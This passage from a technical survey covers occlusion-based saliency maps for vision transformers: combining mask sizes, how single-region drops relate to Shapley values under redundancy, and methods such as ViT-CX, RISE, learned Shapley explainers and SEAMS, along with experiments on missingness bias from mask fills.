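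$$S(p) = \frac{1}{3}\left[d_3(p) + d_{17}(p) + d_{65}(p)\right]$$

Here $d_m(p)$ is the predicted rating for the original image minus the rating with an $m$-pixel square centred on $p$ set to zero. To apply this method to a vision transformer, a researcher would replace the rating with a class logit or another output, make one map per mask size at a stride of one pixel, and average the three values at each pixel. The researcher would rescale the averaged map, if at all, only for display.

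An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 mask positions, so three mask sizes take 150,528 masked runs and six take twice as many. Re Depaolini and Hasson report that one image took around two hours across their 60 trained models, so they used all 60 on only a small sample of images and a single model of each type on the rest.

Masks centred near the edge of the image hang over the border and cover fewer pixels, which makes the test weaker there. A 65-pixel mask fits completely inside a 224-pixel image at only 160 by 160 positions, or 51% of the total, so this weakens the test for almost half of the image. A mask centred on a corner pixel covers 1,089 pixels instead of 4,225.

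The final rescaling can also mislead readers. Re Depaolini and Hasson describe a min–max rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, with red for regions that raise the score and blue for regions that lower it. Ordinary min–max rescaling doesn't keep zero at zero. If the drops in score run from −0.1 to 0.5, a drop of zero becomes −0.67, so a region with no effect looks blue. Dividing every value by the largest absolute drop would avoid this.

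Neither the original application nor the adaptation shows that several mask sizes are better than one. Palazzo and colleagues compared their maps with records of where the same six people had looked. The correlation was 0.357 for maps based on compatibility and 0.173 for maps based on an ordinary image classifier's log-probability for the correct class. Both kinds of map used the same six sizes, so the comparison tests the choice of output to explain, not the number of sizes. Both studies also used only convolutional image networks.

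### Why the largest mask dominates

A plain average gives each map equal weight, but it doesn't give each mask size equal influence. Suppose that evidence is additive, so that each pixel $u$ contributes a fixed amount $e(u)$ to the output and covering it removes that amount. The drop is then the sum over the covered pixels:

$$d_m(p) = \sum_{u \in W_m(p)} e(u)$$

Here $W_m(p)$ is the $m$-pixel square centred on $p$. If the evidence is also evenly spread, every pixel contributes the same amount $\varepsilon$ and the drop is $m^2 \varepsilon$. The three drops are $9\varepsilon$, $289\varepsilon$ and $4225\varepsilon$, which add up to $4523\varepsilon$. The largest mask therefore contributes 4225/4523, or 93%, of the average, the middle one 6% and the smallest 0.2%.

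Using six mask sizes, as Palazzo and colleagues did, makes any single size less dominant but still favours large masks. The 65-pixel mask contributes 74% of the sum, the 33-pixel mask 19%, and the other four together 7%.

With additivity, the average of the three maps is the same as a single blurred map of $e$, even if the evidence is uneven. The blur gives a weight of 1 to pixels in the central 3 by 3 square, 2/3 to those in the rest of the 17 by 17 square and 1/3 to those in the rest of the 65 by 65 square. The outermost zone makes up 87% of the total weight because it contains 3,936 pixels. Most of a pixel's score can therefore come from content outside the 17-pixel square around it.

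Large masks are useful only because models are not additive. If evidence were additive, a researcher could calculate the drop from a large mask by adding up the drops from smaller ones. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows formally that the drop from covering a region is the sum of its pixels' individual contributions plus the interactions that involve them. A larger mask adds more of both, and the interactions can make the drop grow faster or slower than the mask's area.

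The 93% figure is therefore only a reference point. If the model relies on one tiny detail, all three masks produce the same drop when they cover it, and each supplies a third of the average. If two regions are redundant, small masks may produce no drop, and the largest may supply the whole average. A probability drop also can't exceed the original probability. A researcher can check the actual shares by comparing the typical size of the drops in each map before averaging.

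### Ways to balance the sizes

The remedies treat different things as equal. Suppose an image has two important locations, which have the two highest scores in every map. One is a small detail, and any mask that covers it lowers the logit by 1.2. The other is the middle of a large textured area, where each covered pixel lowers the logit by 0.001.

| | Small detail | Textured area |
|---|---|---|
| Drop with a 3-pixel mask | 1.2 | 0.009 |
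| Drop with a 17-pixel mask | 1.2 | 0.289 |
| Drop with a 65-pixel mask | 1.2 | 4.225 |
| Plain average | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Average after dividing each drop by mask area | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Average after rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Average rank (1 is highest) | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The small detail ranks first with three of the methods, but the plain average puts the textured area first. The model and the measurements are the same in every case, so the order differs only because of how the researcher combines the maps from different mask sizes.

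Dividing each drop by the mask's area gives the average drop per covered pixel. When evidence is spread evenly, all three masks then give the same value, as intended. For the small detail, however, dividing by area reverses the original problem, and the smallest mask contributes 97% of the average. It also multiplies any noise in the 3-pixel map by 469 relative to the 65-pixel map. Dividing by area is best suited to estimating how densely evidence is packed, and is a poor way to find regions that matter only as a whole.

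Rescaling each map before averaging gives every size the same range. Rescaling only after averaging, as in the two studies above, leaves the largest mask dominant. However, rescaling first can make a map with almost no signal count as much as the others, and one extreme pixel can determine the scale of a whole map. Leaving out any size whose largest drop is negligible would help, although the researcher then has to choose a threshold.

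Averaging ranks reduces the influence of extreme values. It suits deletion and insertion tests, which use only the order of the scores. But ranks discard the size of each drop, so the difference between first and second place counts the same whether it is 4 or 0.0001. A nearly blank map still produces a full ranking, most of it arbitrary, which counts as much as the others in the average. Ranks also don't show whether a drop was positive or negative unless the researcher reports the sign separately.

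For a transformer with 16-pixel patches, masks 16, 48 and 80 pixels wide are a practical alternative to masks of 3, 17 and 65 pixels. Each is an odd number of patches wide, so it can be centred on a patch and stay aligned with the patch grid, covering 1, 9 or 25 whole patches. Centring all three masks on each of the 196 patches takes 588 masked runs, 256 times fewer than centring three masks on every pixel, but the maps show no detail within a patch.

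Using mask sizes that are whole numbers of patches makes the largest mask less dominant, but if the evidence is additive and evenly spread, the 80-pixel mask still contributes 25/35, or 71%, of a plain average. Giving the sizes similar influence would still require rescaling the maps or averaging their ranks.

Another option is to show each map separately. This avoids having to choose weights and lets the reader see which regions matter only when a large area is masked. The maps need separate colour scales, since on a shared scale the small-mask map could look blank. Each map should then have a label giving its largest drop, because colours on separate scales can't be compared between maps.

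### When averaging hides a disagreement

The main argument for averaging is that there is no particular reason to treat any one mask size as correct. A photograph can contain both a small detail and a large texture that matter, and a map made at one size is likely to understate one of them. Averaging also makes the result depend less on an arbitrary choice of size, which matters given the sensitivity that Bansal and colleagues found. A single map per image is also easier to use when a study compares thousands of images.

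But the choice of sizes and weights is arbitrary too, and an average hides what each size contributed. A moderately bright region could have produced a moderate drop at every size, or no drop with small masks and a large one with the biggest. In the first case, covering a small part of the region is enough to affect the model's output. In the second, covering any one small part has no effect, but covering the whole area does. Because the average doesn't distinguish these cases, it is best used as a summary alongside the separate maps.

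A study can measure how much maps made at different mask sizes disagree by reporting the rank correlation between each pair of maps and the overlap between their highest-scoring regions. The overlap is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either highlights. Re Depaolini and Hasson used this measure at the top 5%, 15% and 25% of pixels to compare heat maps from repeated trainings of the same type of model. Applied to mask sizes, it would show whether a conclusion about the most important region depends on the size of the mask. Reporting both numbers for each image matters because a high average could hide photographs on which the sizes disagree completely.

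Maps made with different mask sizes are bound to disagree somewhat, because a large mask blurs the map even when the evidence is additive. To allow for this, a researcher can use the small-mask map to predict the large-mask one. If the masks cover whole patches, the predicted drop for a 48-pixel mask is the sum of the drops from covering each of its nine patches separately. The comparison should use logits or log-odds, since saturation can make drops in probability non-additive.

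Suppose the nine drops add up to 0.4, but covering all nine patches together lowers the logit by 2.0. The patches can partly substitute for one another, which neither the one-patch map nor the average would show. If the joint drop is much smaller than the sum, losing one patch may already cause most of the drop, or the presence of some patches may lower the logit once others are covered. A map of the difference between the measured and predicted drops shows where in the image this happens, and it needs no further runs of the model.

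## Formal analysis: what removing one region can and cannot detect

A sliding mask measures the effect of removing one region while the rest of the image stays visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many saliency methods in a common notation, notes that this takes only one run of the model per region, while several other methods depend on every combination of visible and hidden regions. An image of 196 patches has $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$, such combinations, and sliding a one-patch mask tests 196 of them.

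A simple model shows what the untested combinations can hide. Divide the image into $n$ regions that don't overlap, and write $f(S)$ for the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. Assume that the fill has no effect of its own, and that

$$f(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} b_{ij}.$$

Here $c$ is the output when nothing is visible and $a_i$ is what region $i$ adds when it is shown alone. The pairwise term $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of showing regions $i$ and $j$ together. It is positive if they reinforce each other and negative if their evidence overlaps.

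Covering region $i$ removes $a_i$ and every pairwise term that involves $i$, so the score drop is

$$d_i = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}.$$

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. Start from an empty image, reveal the regions one at a time in random order, and record how much the output rises when region $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders. Region $i$ always brings $a_i$, but it brings $b_{ij}$ only if region $j$ is already visible, which is true in half of the orders. Therefore

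$$\phi_i = a_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}.$$

Shapley values split each pairwise term equally between its two regions, so they add up to the output for the full image minus the output for the empty image. The sum of the drops counts each pairwise term twice, once for each region. Real networks also have terms that appear only when three or more regions are visible together. For a term that involves $k$ regions, each region's drop includes the whole term and each region's Shapley value includes $1/k$ of it.

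A researcher can't recover the single-region and pairwise terms from the map alone, because 196 patches give only 196 drops, while there are 196 single-region terms and 19,110 pairwise terms to solve for.

### When either region is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose two regions contain all the evidence for a class, and the output is 1 when the model recognises the class and 0 when it doesn't. The table compares a model for which either region is enough, a model that needs both, and a model that adds 0.5 to the output for each region.

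| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-region terms $a_1$, $a_2$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Pairwise term $b_{12}$ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both regions visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one visible | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Drop for each region | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value of each region | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Drop when one mask covers both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two regions are fully redundant, either one is enough to preserve the model's output. Covering them one at a time therefore causes no drop, and the map is blank over the only evidence the model uses. A score of zero shows only that covering the region doesn't change the output while the rest of the image is visible, so the model may still use that region.

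When both regions are needed, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two drops add up to twice the output, so the scores can't be read as shares of the prediction.

The Shapley values reveal the evidence in all three models but are identical in all three, so only the drops of 0, 1 and ½ distinguish the models. The Shapley value is the better guide to whether a region contains evidence, but a researcher who wants to know whether the prediction would survive the loss of that region needs the drop.

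A mask large enough to cover both regions changes the first case completely, because it lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the pairwise model, the joint drop for two regions is

$$d_{12} = d_1 + d_2 - b_{12},$$

so three measurements are enough to solve for the pairwise term. When either region is enough, $b_{12} = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. This puts into symbols the comparison between summed and joint drops described above for masks of different sizes.

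A mask large enough to cover two redundant regions detects the redundancy but does not locate the evidence. Suppose the regions are in columns 1 and 3 of a row, and the mask is three columns wide. Only the mask position centred on column 2 covers both. If the map assigns each drop in the model's score to the centre of the mask, it is bright at column 2, which contains no evidence, and blank at columns 1 and 3.

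The two regions must also be close enough for one mask to cover both. A 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of patches. A mask of 3 by 3 patches can cover both patches in 10% of these pairs, and a mask of 5 by 5 can cover both in 29%. Two goldfish ten columns apart would need an 11 by 11 mask, which hides 62% of the image. Hiding two separate squares at once avoids this limit. If the image is cut into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, testing every pair takes 1,176 runs. But if a third region is also enough on its own, hiding any of these pairs still produces a drop of zero.

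Whether two regions count as redundant also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the log-odds of a class are −3 for an empty image and each of two regions adds 6. Covering either region then lowers the log-odds by 6, and the pairwise term is zero. The probability, however, is 0.9999 for the full image, 0.953 with one region covered and 0.047 with both covered. Covering one region lowers it by 0.047 and covering both lowers it by 0.95, so saturation alone can make two regions look redundant.

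### Why independent features are not enough

The formulas above show that a drop differs from the Shapley value by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j b_{ij}$, and those terms depend on how the model combines regions, not on how the regions vary together in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single coalition, meaning a single set of visible features. Their claim that this estimate is unbiased when the features inside the mask are independent of those outside it contradicts the formulas.

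Even when features are independent, the drop in output from removing one feature can be a wrong estimate of its Shapley value. In a small example, two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The input to explain has both at 1, and a feature is removed by averaging the output over its possible values. The output is then 1 if both features or either one is known, and ¾ if neither is known. Removing either feature alone therefore causes no drop, but each feature's Shapley value is ⅛, half of the ¼ difference between knowing both features and knowing neither.

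The drop from removing a feature equals its Shapley value if the model has no interactions between features, or if those interactions happen to cancel. When the model adds up separate contributions and the fill is fixed, the two are equal however strongly the features depend on one another. Independence between features matters for a different reason, which is that it makes two definitions of a missing feature equivalent: drawing a replacement from the whole dataset and drawing one that fits the rest of the input. Sarpong and Commey make this point when they define Shapley values.

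The paper's own comparison of methods also conflicts with the claim that occlusion gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. The comparison lists exact Shapley values as complete, meaning that they add up to the change in output, but does not list occlusion as complete. With a fixed fill, an occlusion score involves no random sampling, so it could be unbiased only if it equaled the Shapley value. Occlusion scores would then be complete too.

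### Redundancy in vision transformers

Self-attention lets a transformer easily use evidence from either of two distant regions. Consider a simplified attention head in which the class token averages values from 196 patch tokens. Two patches show the object and have the value 1, and the others have 0. Suppose the class token gives each of these two patches 2,000 times as much weight as any other patch. The average is then 4,000/4,194, or 0.95. If a mask reduces one of the two to the value and weight of the other patches, the average is 2,000/2,195, or 0.91. The average falls to zero only when both are masked.

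This happens because attention weights must sum to one, so most of the weight that the covered patch loses goes to the other patch with evidence. The effect depends on how much more weight the head gives to patches with evidence than to the rest. If the ratio is 20 instead of 2,000, covering one patch with evidence cuts the average almost in half, from 0.17 to 0.09.

A sliding mask changes the pixels before the first layer, so it removes a region's content before any token can copy it. Copying between tokens therefore doesn't by itself prevent the mask from revealing a region's effect on the output. The mask can miss a region's contribution when another part of the image can also support the output.

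All of this also applies to convolutional networks, since they too can pool evidence from distant places. But Naseer and colleagues found that transformers' class scores change unusually little when patches are missing, which is what redundancy would produce.

*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) calls this situation causal overdetermination, a term from philosophy for when two or more causes of an event occur and each would have been sufficient on its own. The paper suggests that overdetermination may be ubiquitous in learning systems. In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the term to vision transformers and designed a saliency method that accounts for overdetermination.

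Xie and colleagues tested how common overdetermination is by applying dozens of different masks to each image and averaging the resulting class scores. For a Base-size transformer, the average stayed above 0.9 on 21% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This shows that the prediction often survives many different masks, but it is only a rough measure of redundant evidence. The masks were soft, so they dimmed many pixels without fully hiding them. The scores were also probabilities, which can stay near 1 even when a mask removes some of the evidence. Xie and colleagues give no equivalent figure for a convolutional network, so the result doesn't show that transformers are more prone to overdetermination.

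### How ViT-CX works

ViT-CX takes its masks from the model's own activations and uses them to keep parts of the image instead of removing a square.

1. Take the patch tokens from the attention module of a late layer, usually the last. In the Base model each token has 768 numbers, so the tokens form 768 grids of 14 by 14 values.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and rescale it to run from zero to one. Each grid is now a soft mask, in which one keeps a pixel and zero blacks it out.
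3. Merge masks that are nearly the same. The average similarity between them was 0.92 on a scale where identical masks score 1, and merging left about 63 masks per image.
4. Apply each mask to the image, run the model and record the class score.
5. Give each pixel the sum of the scores of all the masks, weighted by how much each mask kept of that pixel, then divide by the pixel's average visibility.

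The last step contains the response to overdetermination. Write $s_k$ for the score of mask $M_k$, $\mu$ for the average of the $K$ scores and $\rho(p)$ for the average visibility of pixel $p$. Before the division, the pixel's total is

$$\sum_k s_k M_k(p) = \sum_k (s_k - \mu) M_k(p) + \mu K \rho(p).$$

When almost every mask preserves the prediction, the differences $s_k - \mu$ are small and the second part dominates. The map then mostly shows which pixels the masks happened to keep most often. In an example with a dogsled, the uncorrected map closely resembled a map of mask coverage. Dividing by $\rho(p)$ turns the second part into the constant $\mu K$, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display.

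Xie and colleagues also correct the scores in step 4 for the effect of the mask's shape. One mask blacked out a goldfish but left its outline, and the model still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. Adding slight random noise to the hidden pixels reduced this to 0.005. The corrected score is

$$s_k = f(x \odot M_k + \epsilon_k) + \left[f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_k)\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_k$ is noise that is strongest where the mask hides most. The part in brackets adds back whatever the noise alone takes away from the intact image.

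On 5,000 ImageNet images, the Base transformer scored 0.161 on deletion and 0.620 on insertion with ViT-CX maps, and the brightest point fell on the object in 86% of cases. These were the best results among the 12 methods tested on that model, including the sliding mask and RISE. Tests on a second transformer, DeiT-B, show how much each component contributes:

| Version of ViT-CX | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest point on the object |
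|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method, about 70 masks | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.9% |
| All 768 masks, without merging | 0.232 | 0.810 | 85.5% |
| 5,000 random masks instead | 0.323 | 0.734 | 75.1% |
| Without the noise correction | 0.281 | 0.742 | 77.8% |
| Without dividing by visibility | 0.303 | 0.727 | 74.4% |

The complete method took 1.15 seconds per image, compared with 78 seconds for the random masks. Dividing by visibility clearly improves the scores, but they cover all the images together, so they don't show whether the gain came from the overdetermined images. Measuring the gain on those images separately would directly test the argument for dividing by visibility.

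When either region is enough for the prediction, a ViT-CX map can highlight both. In an image of two goldfish, a mask that keeps only one fish gets a high score, whichever fish it keeps. This requires the model to have activations that separate the two. If every activation grid highlights both fish together, the map can't show that one would have been enough.

### Random masks with several regions hidden

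RISE's random masks also hide several regions at once. A pixel's score is the average output over the runs in which that pixel was visible:

$$S(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M) \mid M(p) = 1\right] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(p)]} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\, M_k(p).$$

To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switch each cell of the grid on or off with equal probability, then enlarge the grid smoothly to avoid sharp edges and shift it at random. They don't mask pixels independently, partly because scattered changes to single pixels can alter a model's output erratically.

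In the pairwise model, if each region is visible independently with probability ½, revealing region $i$ raises the average output by $a_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j b_{ij}$, which is its Shapley value. The RISE score of a region is therefore a constant plus half of its Shapley value, so RISE scores and Shapley values rank regions in the same order. This result is exact only when interactions are pairwise and regions are masked independently, but the smooth, shifted masks that RISE uses make neighbouring pixels appear and disappear together.

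When either of two regions is enough, each gets a RISE score of 1, while an irrelevant region gets 0.75 because at least one of the two is visible in three-quarters of the runs. When both are needed, each gets 0.5 and an irrelevant region gets 0.25. The relevant regions score higher in both cases, but the two maps look identical once they are rescaled for display, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart as sliding-mask maps can.

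RISE needs thousands of runs per image, up to 8,000 in the original tests, and sampling adds noise. With 4,000 masks, each pixel is visible in about 2,000 runs, so the standard error of its average score can be as large as 0.011 when the score is a probability. This noise can hide smaller differences between regions. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes.

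### Shapley values learned by a second transformer

Computing exact Shapley values would require the output for every set of patches. For $n$ patches, with $N$ the set of all of them, the general definition is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right].$$

The sliding mask measures only the term in which $S$ contains every other patch. KernelSHAP, a standard method for approximating Shapley values, samples many sets of patches and fits an additive model to the results. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples per image to converge. They instead trained a second transformer, the explainer, to predict the Shapley values directly.

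They first fine-tuned the classifier to handle incomplete images. They hid a random number of patches by blocking attention to their tokens (token dropping), and trained the classifier to match the original model's prediction for the whole image. Ideally, the fine-tuned classifier's output for a partly hidden image is then the original model's average prediction over everything the hidden patches might have contained.

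The explainer takes an image and outputs one score per patch for every class. To train it, Covert and colleagues drew random sets of patches and compared the scores with the adapted classifier's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(f(S) - f(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat{\phi}_i\Big)^2\right].$$

Here $\hat{\phi}_i$ is the explainer's score for patch $i$ and $\varnothing$ is the image with every patch hidden. A final adjustment makes the scores add up to the output for the full image minus the output for $\varnothing$. If the sets are drawn from a particular distribution that favours very small and very large sets, the exact Shapley values minimise this loss. The explainer can therefore learn them without training on precomputed Shapley values.

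Covert and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. The average distance between the predicted and exact values, treating the scores for an image as one vector, is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{n-1}\left(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*\right)}, \qquad H_{n-1} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact values. For 196 patches this is about 3.4 times the square root of the excess loss. The bound shows that better training leads towards the right answer. It does not certify a particular map, because nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$ in advance and the bound applies only to the average over images.

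Training the explainer on two graphics cards took 19 hours for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 60 hours for a set of X-ray images. One run of the trained explainer produces a map about as accurate as one KernelSHAP produces with 120,000 model runs. Xie and colleagues object that the computation required has limited testing to small datasets, and that the explainer is another black box that may itself need explaining.

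The experiments directly tested whether scores for single patches predict the effect of removing groups of patches. On ImageNette, the correlation between the summed scores of random groups and the actual drop in the true class's output was 0.14 for a one-patch mask, 0.70 for RISE and 0.71 for the learned Shapley values. RISE's figure is misleading. Removing more patches usually lowers the output for the true class, so any map with only positive scores will correlate with the drop, and several gradient maps of this kind also reached 0.70. For the other classes, the correlation was −0.68 for RISE, 0.67 for the learned values and near zero for the one-patch mask.

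These results support the formal argument that the drops from removing single patches poorly predict the effect of removing many at once. But the comparison is biased towards the learned values, because the test relied on the same adapted classifier used to train the explainer, whereas the one-patch drops came from painting patches black.

### Keeping a region instead of removing it

A region is necessary for an output if the output is lost without it, and sufficient if the region preserves the output on its own. A sliding mask tests necessity. To test sufficiency, a researcher can cover everything except one square and record how far the output rises above its value for an empty image. In the pairwise model, this rise is $a_i$. It is 1 for both regions when either is enough and 0 for both when both are needed, so this test misses the regions in the case where the sliding mask detects them.

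For pairwise interactions, the average of the two measurements is the Shapley value:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Big(a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}\Big) + a_i\right] = a_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}.$$

Computing both maps for 196 patches takes 392 runs, plus one run each for the full and the empty image. The second map has a practical weakness because the model must classify the image from a single visible patch, which may not contain enough information to recognise any class. Larger squares help, for the same reason that a larger sliding mask does.

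Other methods search for a set of regions instead of scoring each one. *Explaining by Removing* distinguishes between finding a small set whose removal lowers the output and finding a small set that keeps the output high. When either of two regions is enough to keep the output high, the smallest set to remove is both regions, and the smallest set to keep is either one. When both are needed, removing either one lowers the output, so the smallest set to keep is both. A search for the smallest set can therefore return one region and leave out another that is just as good.

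Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for a set to keep. Their method, SEAMS, adjusts a soft mask to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert g(A(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \right\rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha.$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, which can be a class probability, the class token's vector or the patch tokens. The image $\tilde{x}$ keeps the pixels the mask selects and fills the rest with a mixture of a distorted copy and a heavily blurred copy of the same photograph. $A$ applies random crops, shifts and colour changes so the result doesn't depend on exact alignment. The budget $\alpha$ limits how much of the image the mask can keep, and $\lambda$ penalises larger budgets. Each map takes 2,000 optimisation steps and requires gradients from the model.

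Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on several vision transformers and on the convolutional ConvNeXt. It produced compact masks that changed little between random starting points. The masks for different architectures often kept different regions while preserving the models' outputs about equally well. A stable mask doesn't rule out a second sufficient region. If either of two goldfish is enough to preserve the output, the penalty favours keeping only one, and every run might keep the same one.

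A search can also combine the two aims. *Explaining by Removing* describes an objective that rewards a set for preserving the output when kept and for destroying it when removed:

$$\max_S \; f(S) - \gamma f(N \setminus S) - \lambda |S|.$$

Here $\gamma$ weights the removal test and $\lambda$ again penalises larger sets. If $\lambda$ is smaller than both 1 and $\gamma$, the best set contains both regions, whether either alone is enough or both are needed. The search finds all the evidence either way but, like the Shapley value, doesn't show whether one region would have been enough.

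## Experiments with masked images: lost content or the mask itself?

The pairwise model above assumed that the fill has no effect of its own. On a real image, a mask removes whatever was in the square and also adds something, such as a black shape with four sharp edges. The score drop at mask position $k$ is therefore

$$d_k = c_k + b_k,$$

where $c_k$ comes from the lost content and $b_k$ from the fill. If $b_k$ were the same at every position, it would raise the whole map evenly and leave the ranking of regions unchanged. An uneven $b_k$ does more harm. A black square stands out more on snow than on a night sky, so a map could mark the snow as important only because the mask is conspicuous there.

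One run of the model gives only the sum of the two terms. To learn about $b_k$, researchers have masked content that shouldn't matter, or removed the same content in different ways.

### How much black a transformer tolerates

Naseer and colleagues blacked out patches in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted how often each model still gave the correct label. Despite its name, their PatchDrop procedure blackens pixels and leaves the tokens in place. In one version they chose the patches at random and averaged the accuracy over five draws. In two others they removed the most or the least salient patches, ranked by the attention of DINO, a separate transformer trained without labels, whose attention tends to follow objects. In these two versions they measured how much they removed by share of attention rather than area, because half of the foreground attention may fall on a tenth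 of the pixels.

With a random half of the patches blacked out, ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% of images correctly, which is chance level for 1000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly even with 90% of the patches blacked out. Transformers also kept more of their accuracy when the salient or the non-salient patches were removed first.

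Lost content alone is a poor explanation for ResNet-50's collapse, since the half-black images still contained enough for DeiT-S to recognise most of them. Another experiment in the study supports this. Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel canvas, which kept the whole picture in view but with less detail. ResNet-50 classified about 5% of these images correctly, and DeiT-S 63%. The transformers lost accuracy too, with DeiT-B falling from 81.7% on the originals to about 69%, although some of that drop must come from the smaller objects.

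Accuracy is a coarse measure of the effect of masking because it changes only when another class overtakes the correct one, whereas a saliency map records every change in the score. The vectors used to compute the predictions reveal smaller changes. With half of the patches black, DeiT-B's class token had an average correlation of 0.77 with the class token for the intact image, compared with 0.13 for the corresponding vector in ResNet-50. A transformer can therefore predict the same class even when its internal representation has changed noticeably.

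With 50% of the image hidden, the models generally did worse when the black pixels were scattered singly than when they formed patches. Scattered pixels damage all 196 of a transformer's tokens, while masking whole patches leaves half of them intact. The transformers did best with masks whose size was a multiple of the patch size. Shifting the masks off the patch grid left the overall pattern unchanged but considerably lowered the accuracy of one large model, ViT-L. Naseer and colleagues suggest this was because ViT-L was trained without the extensive augmentation used for the DeiT family.

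Training affects how well models of the same type tolerate masking. *Growing to See* (2026), a paper on more efficient pretraining for vision transformers, reports that with half of the input masked, a model trained with one scheme kept about 75% of its normal accuracy, while the baseline kept about 52%. Robustness measured on one transformer is therefore a weak guide to the size of $b_k$ in another.

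### Missingness bias in ResNet-50 and ViT-S

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, introduced the term "missingness bias" for distortion of a model's output caused by the way image content was removed, rather than by the loss of that content. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with the same basic augmentation, which removes one possible explanation for the gap that Naseer and colleagues found. They then removed 16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, in random order, most salient first or least salient first, painting the patches black for ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for ViT-S.

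Their opening example is a photograph of a flatworm. When some patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. A grid of black squares looks a little like a crossword. ViT-S labelled the masked photograph "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

The same thing happened across the dataset. ImageNet's classes are about equally common in the validation images, so a model's predictions should be spread roughly evenly. When half of each image was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed evenly spread.

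ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which is hard to explain by lost content. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When ViT-S changed its label, the new label was usually related to the old one.

This comparison changes both the model and the method of removal, so it can't show which of them helped. Jain and colleagues report a more useful result for sliding masks in an appendix, where they also painted patches black for ViT-S. With painted patches, ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures, but more than it did with dropped tokens. So most of the improvement came with changing the model, and a painted mask still has some effect of its own on a transformer. They plot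 these results as curves without giving the numbers.

The experiments also remove far more of the image than a sliding mask does. A typical example has 75 of 196 patches missing, while a 16-pixel mask hides one patch and a 48-pixel mask hides nine. The bias from a single square is probably smaller, but so is the drop the researcher is trying to measure.

### Token dropping, step by step

A convolutional network slides its filters over a continuous grid and needs a value at every pixel. Self-attention can take a set of tokens of any size, so a researcher can leave some out:

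1. Turn the original image into patch tokens with position embeddings, as usual.
2. Delete the tokens whose patches lie under the mask.
3. Pass the class token and the remaining patch tokens through the layers. The remaining tokens keep their original position embeddings, so the patches on either side of the gap don't close up.
4. Record the chosen output and subtract it from the output for the full set of tokens.

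The researcher has to delete tokens before the first layer, because after that the remaining tokens already hold information from the deleted ones. If images in a batch lose different numbers of tokens, the researcher can pad the shorter sequences with dummy tokens and block attention to them. A sliding mask aligned with the patch grid always removes the same number of tokens, so every masked run for a one-patch map uses 195 patch tokens.

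A model that has always received 196 patches might work poorly with fewer. To check this, Jain and colleagues retrained both models with a random half of the patches missing. Retraining made ResNet-50 much less likely to change its label when patches were missing. It made little difference to ViT-S, so the transformer could already handle missing tokens.

### Eight fill colours

If a saliency map reflects the photograph, the colour of the mask should hardly matter. Jain and colleagues tested this with LIME, a method that hides many random sets of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the regions left visible. Each region's weight in that model is its importance. They ran LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and measured how much the most important regions overlapped for each of the 28 pairs of colours.

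For ResNet-50, the overlap was almost as low as between random explanations. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the overlap was perfect only because token dropping uses no colour, so it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. The paper plots the fairer comparison, a ViT-S with painted patches, but gives no numbers for it.

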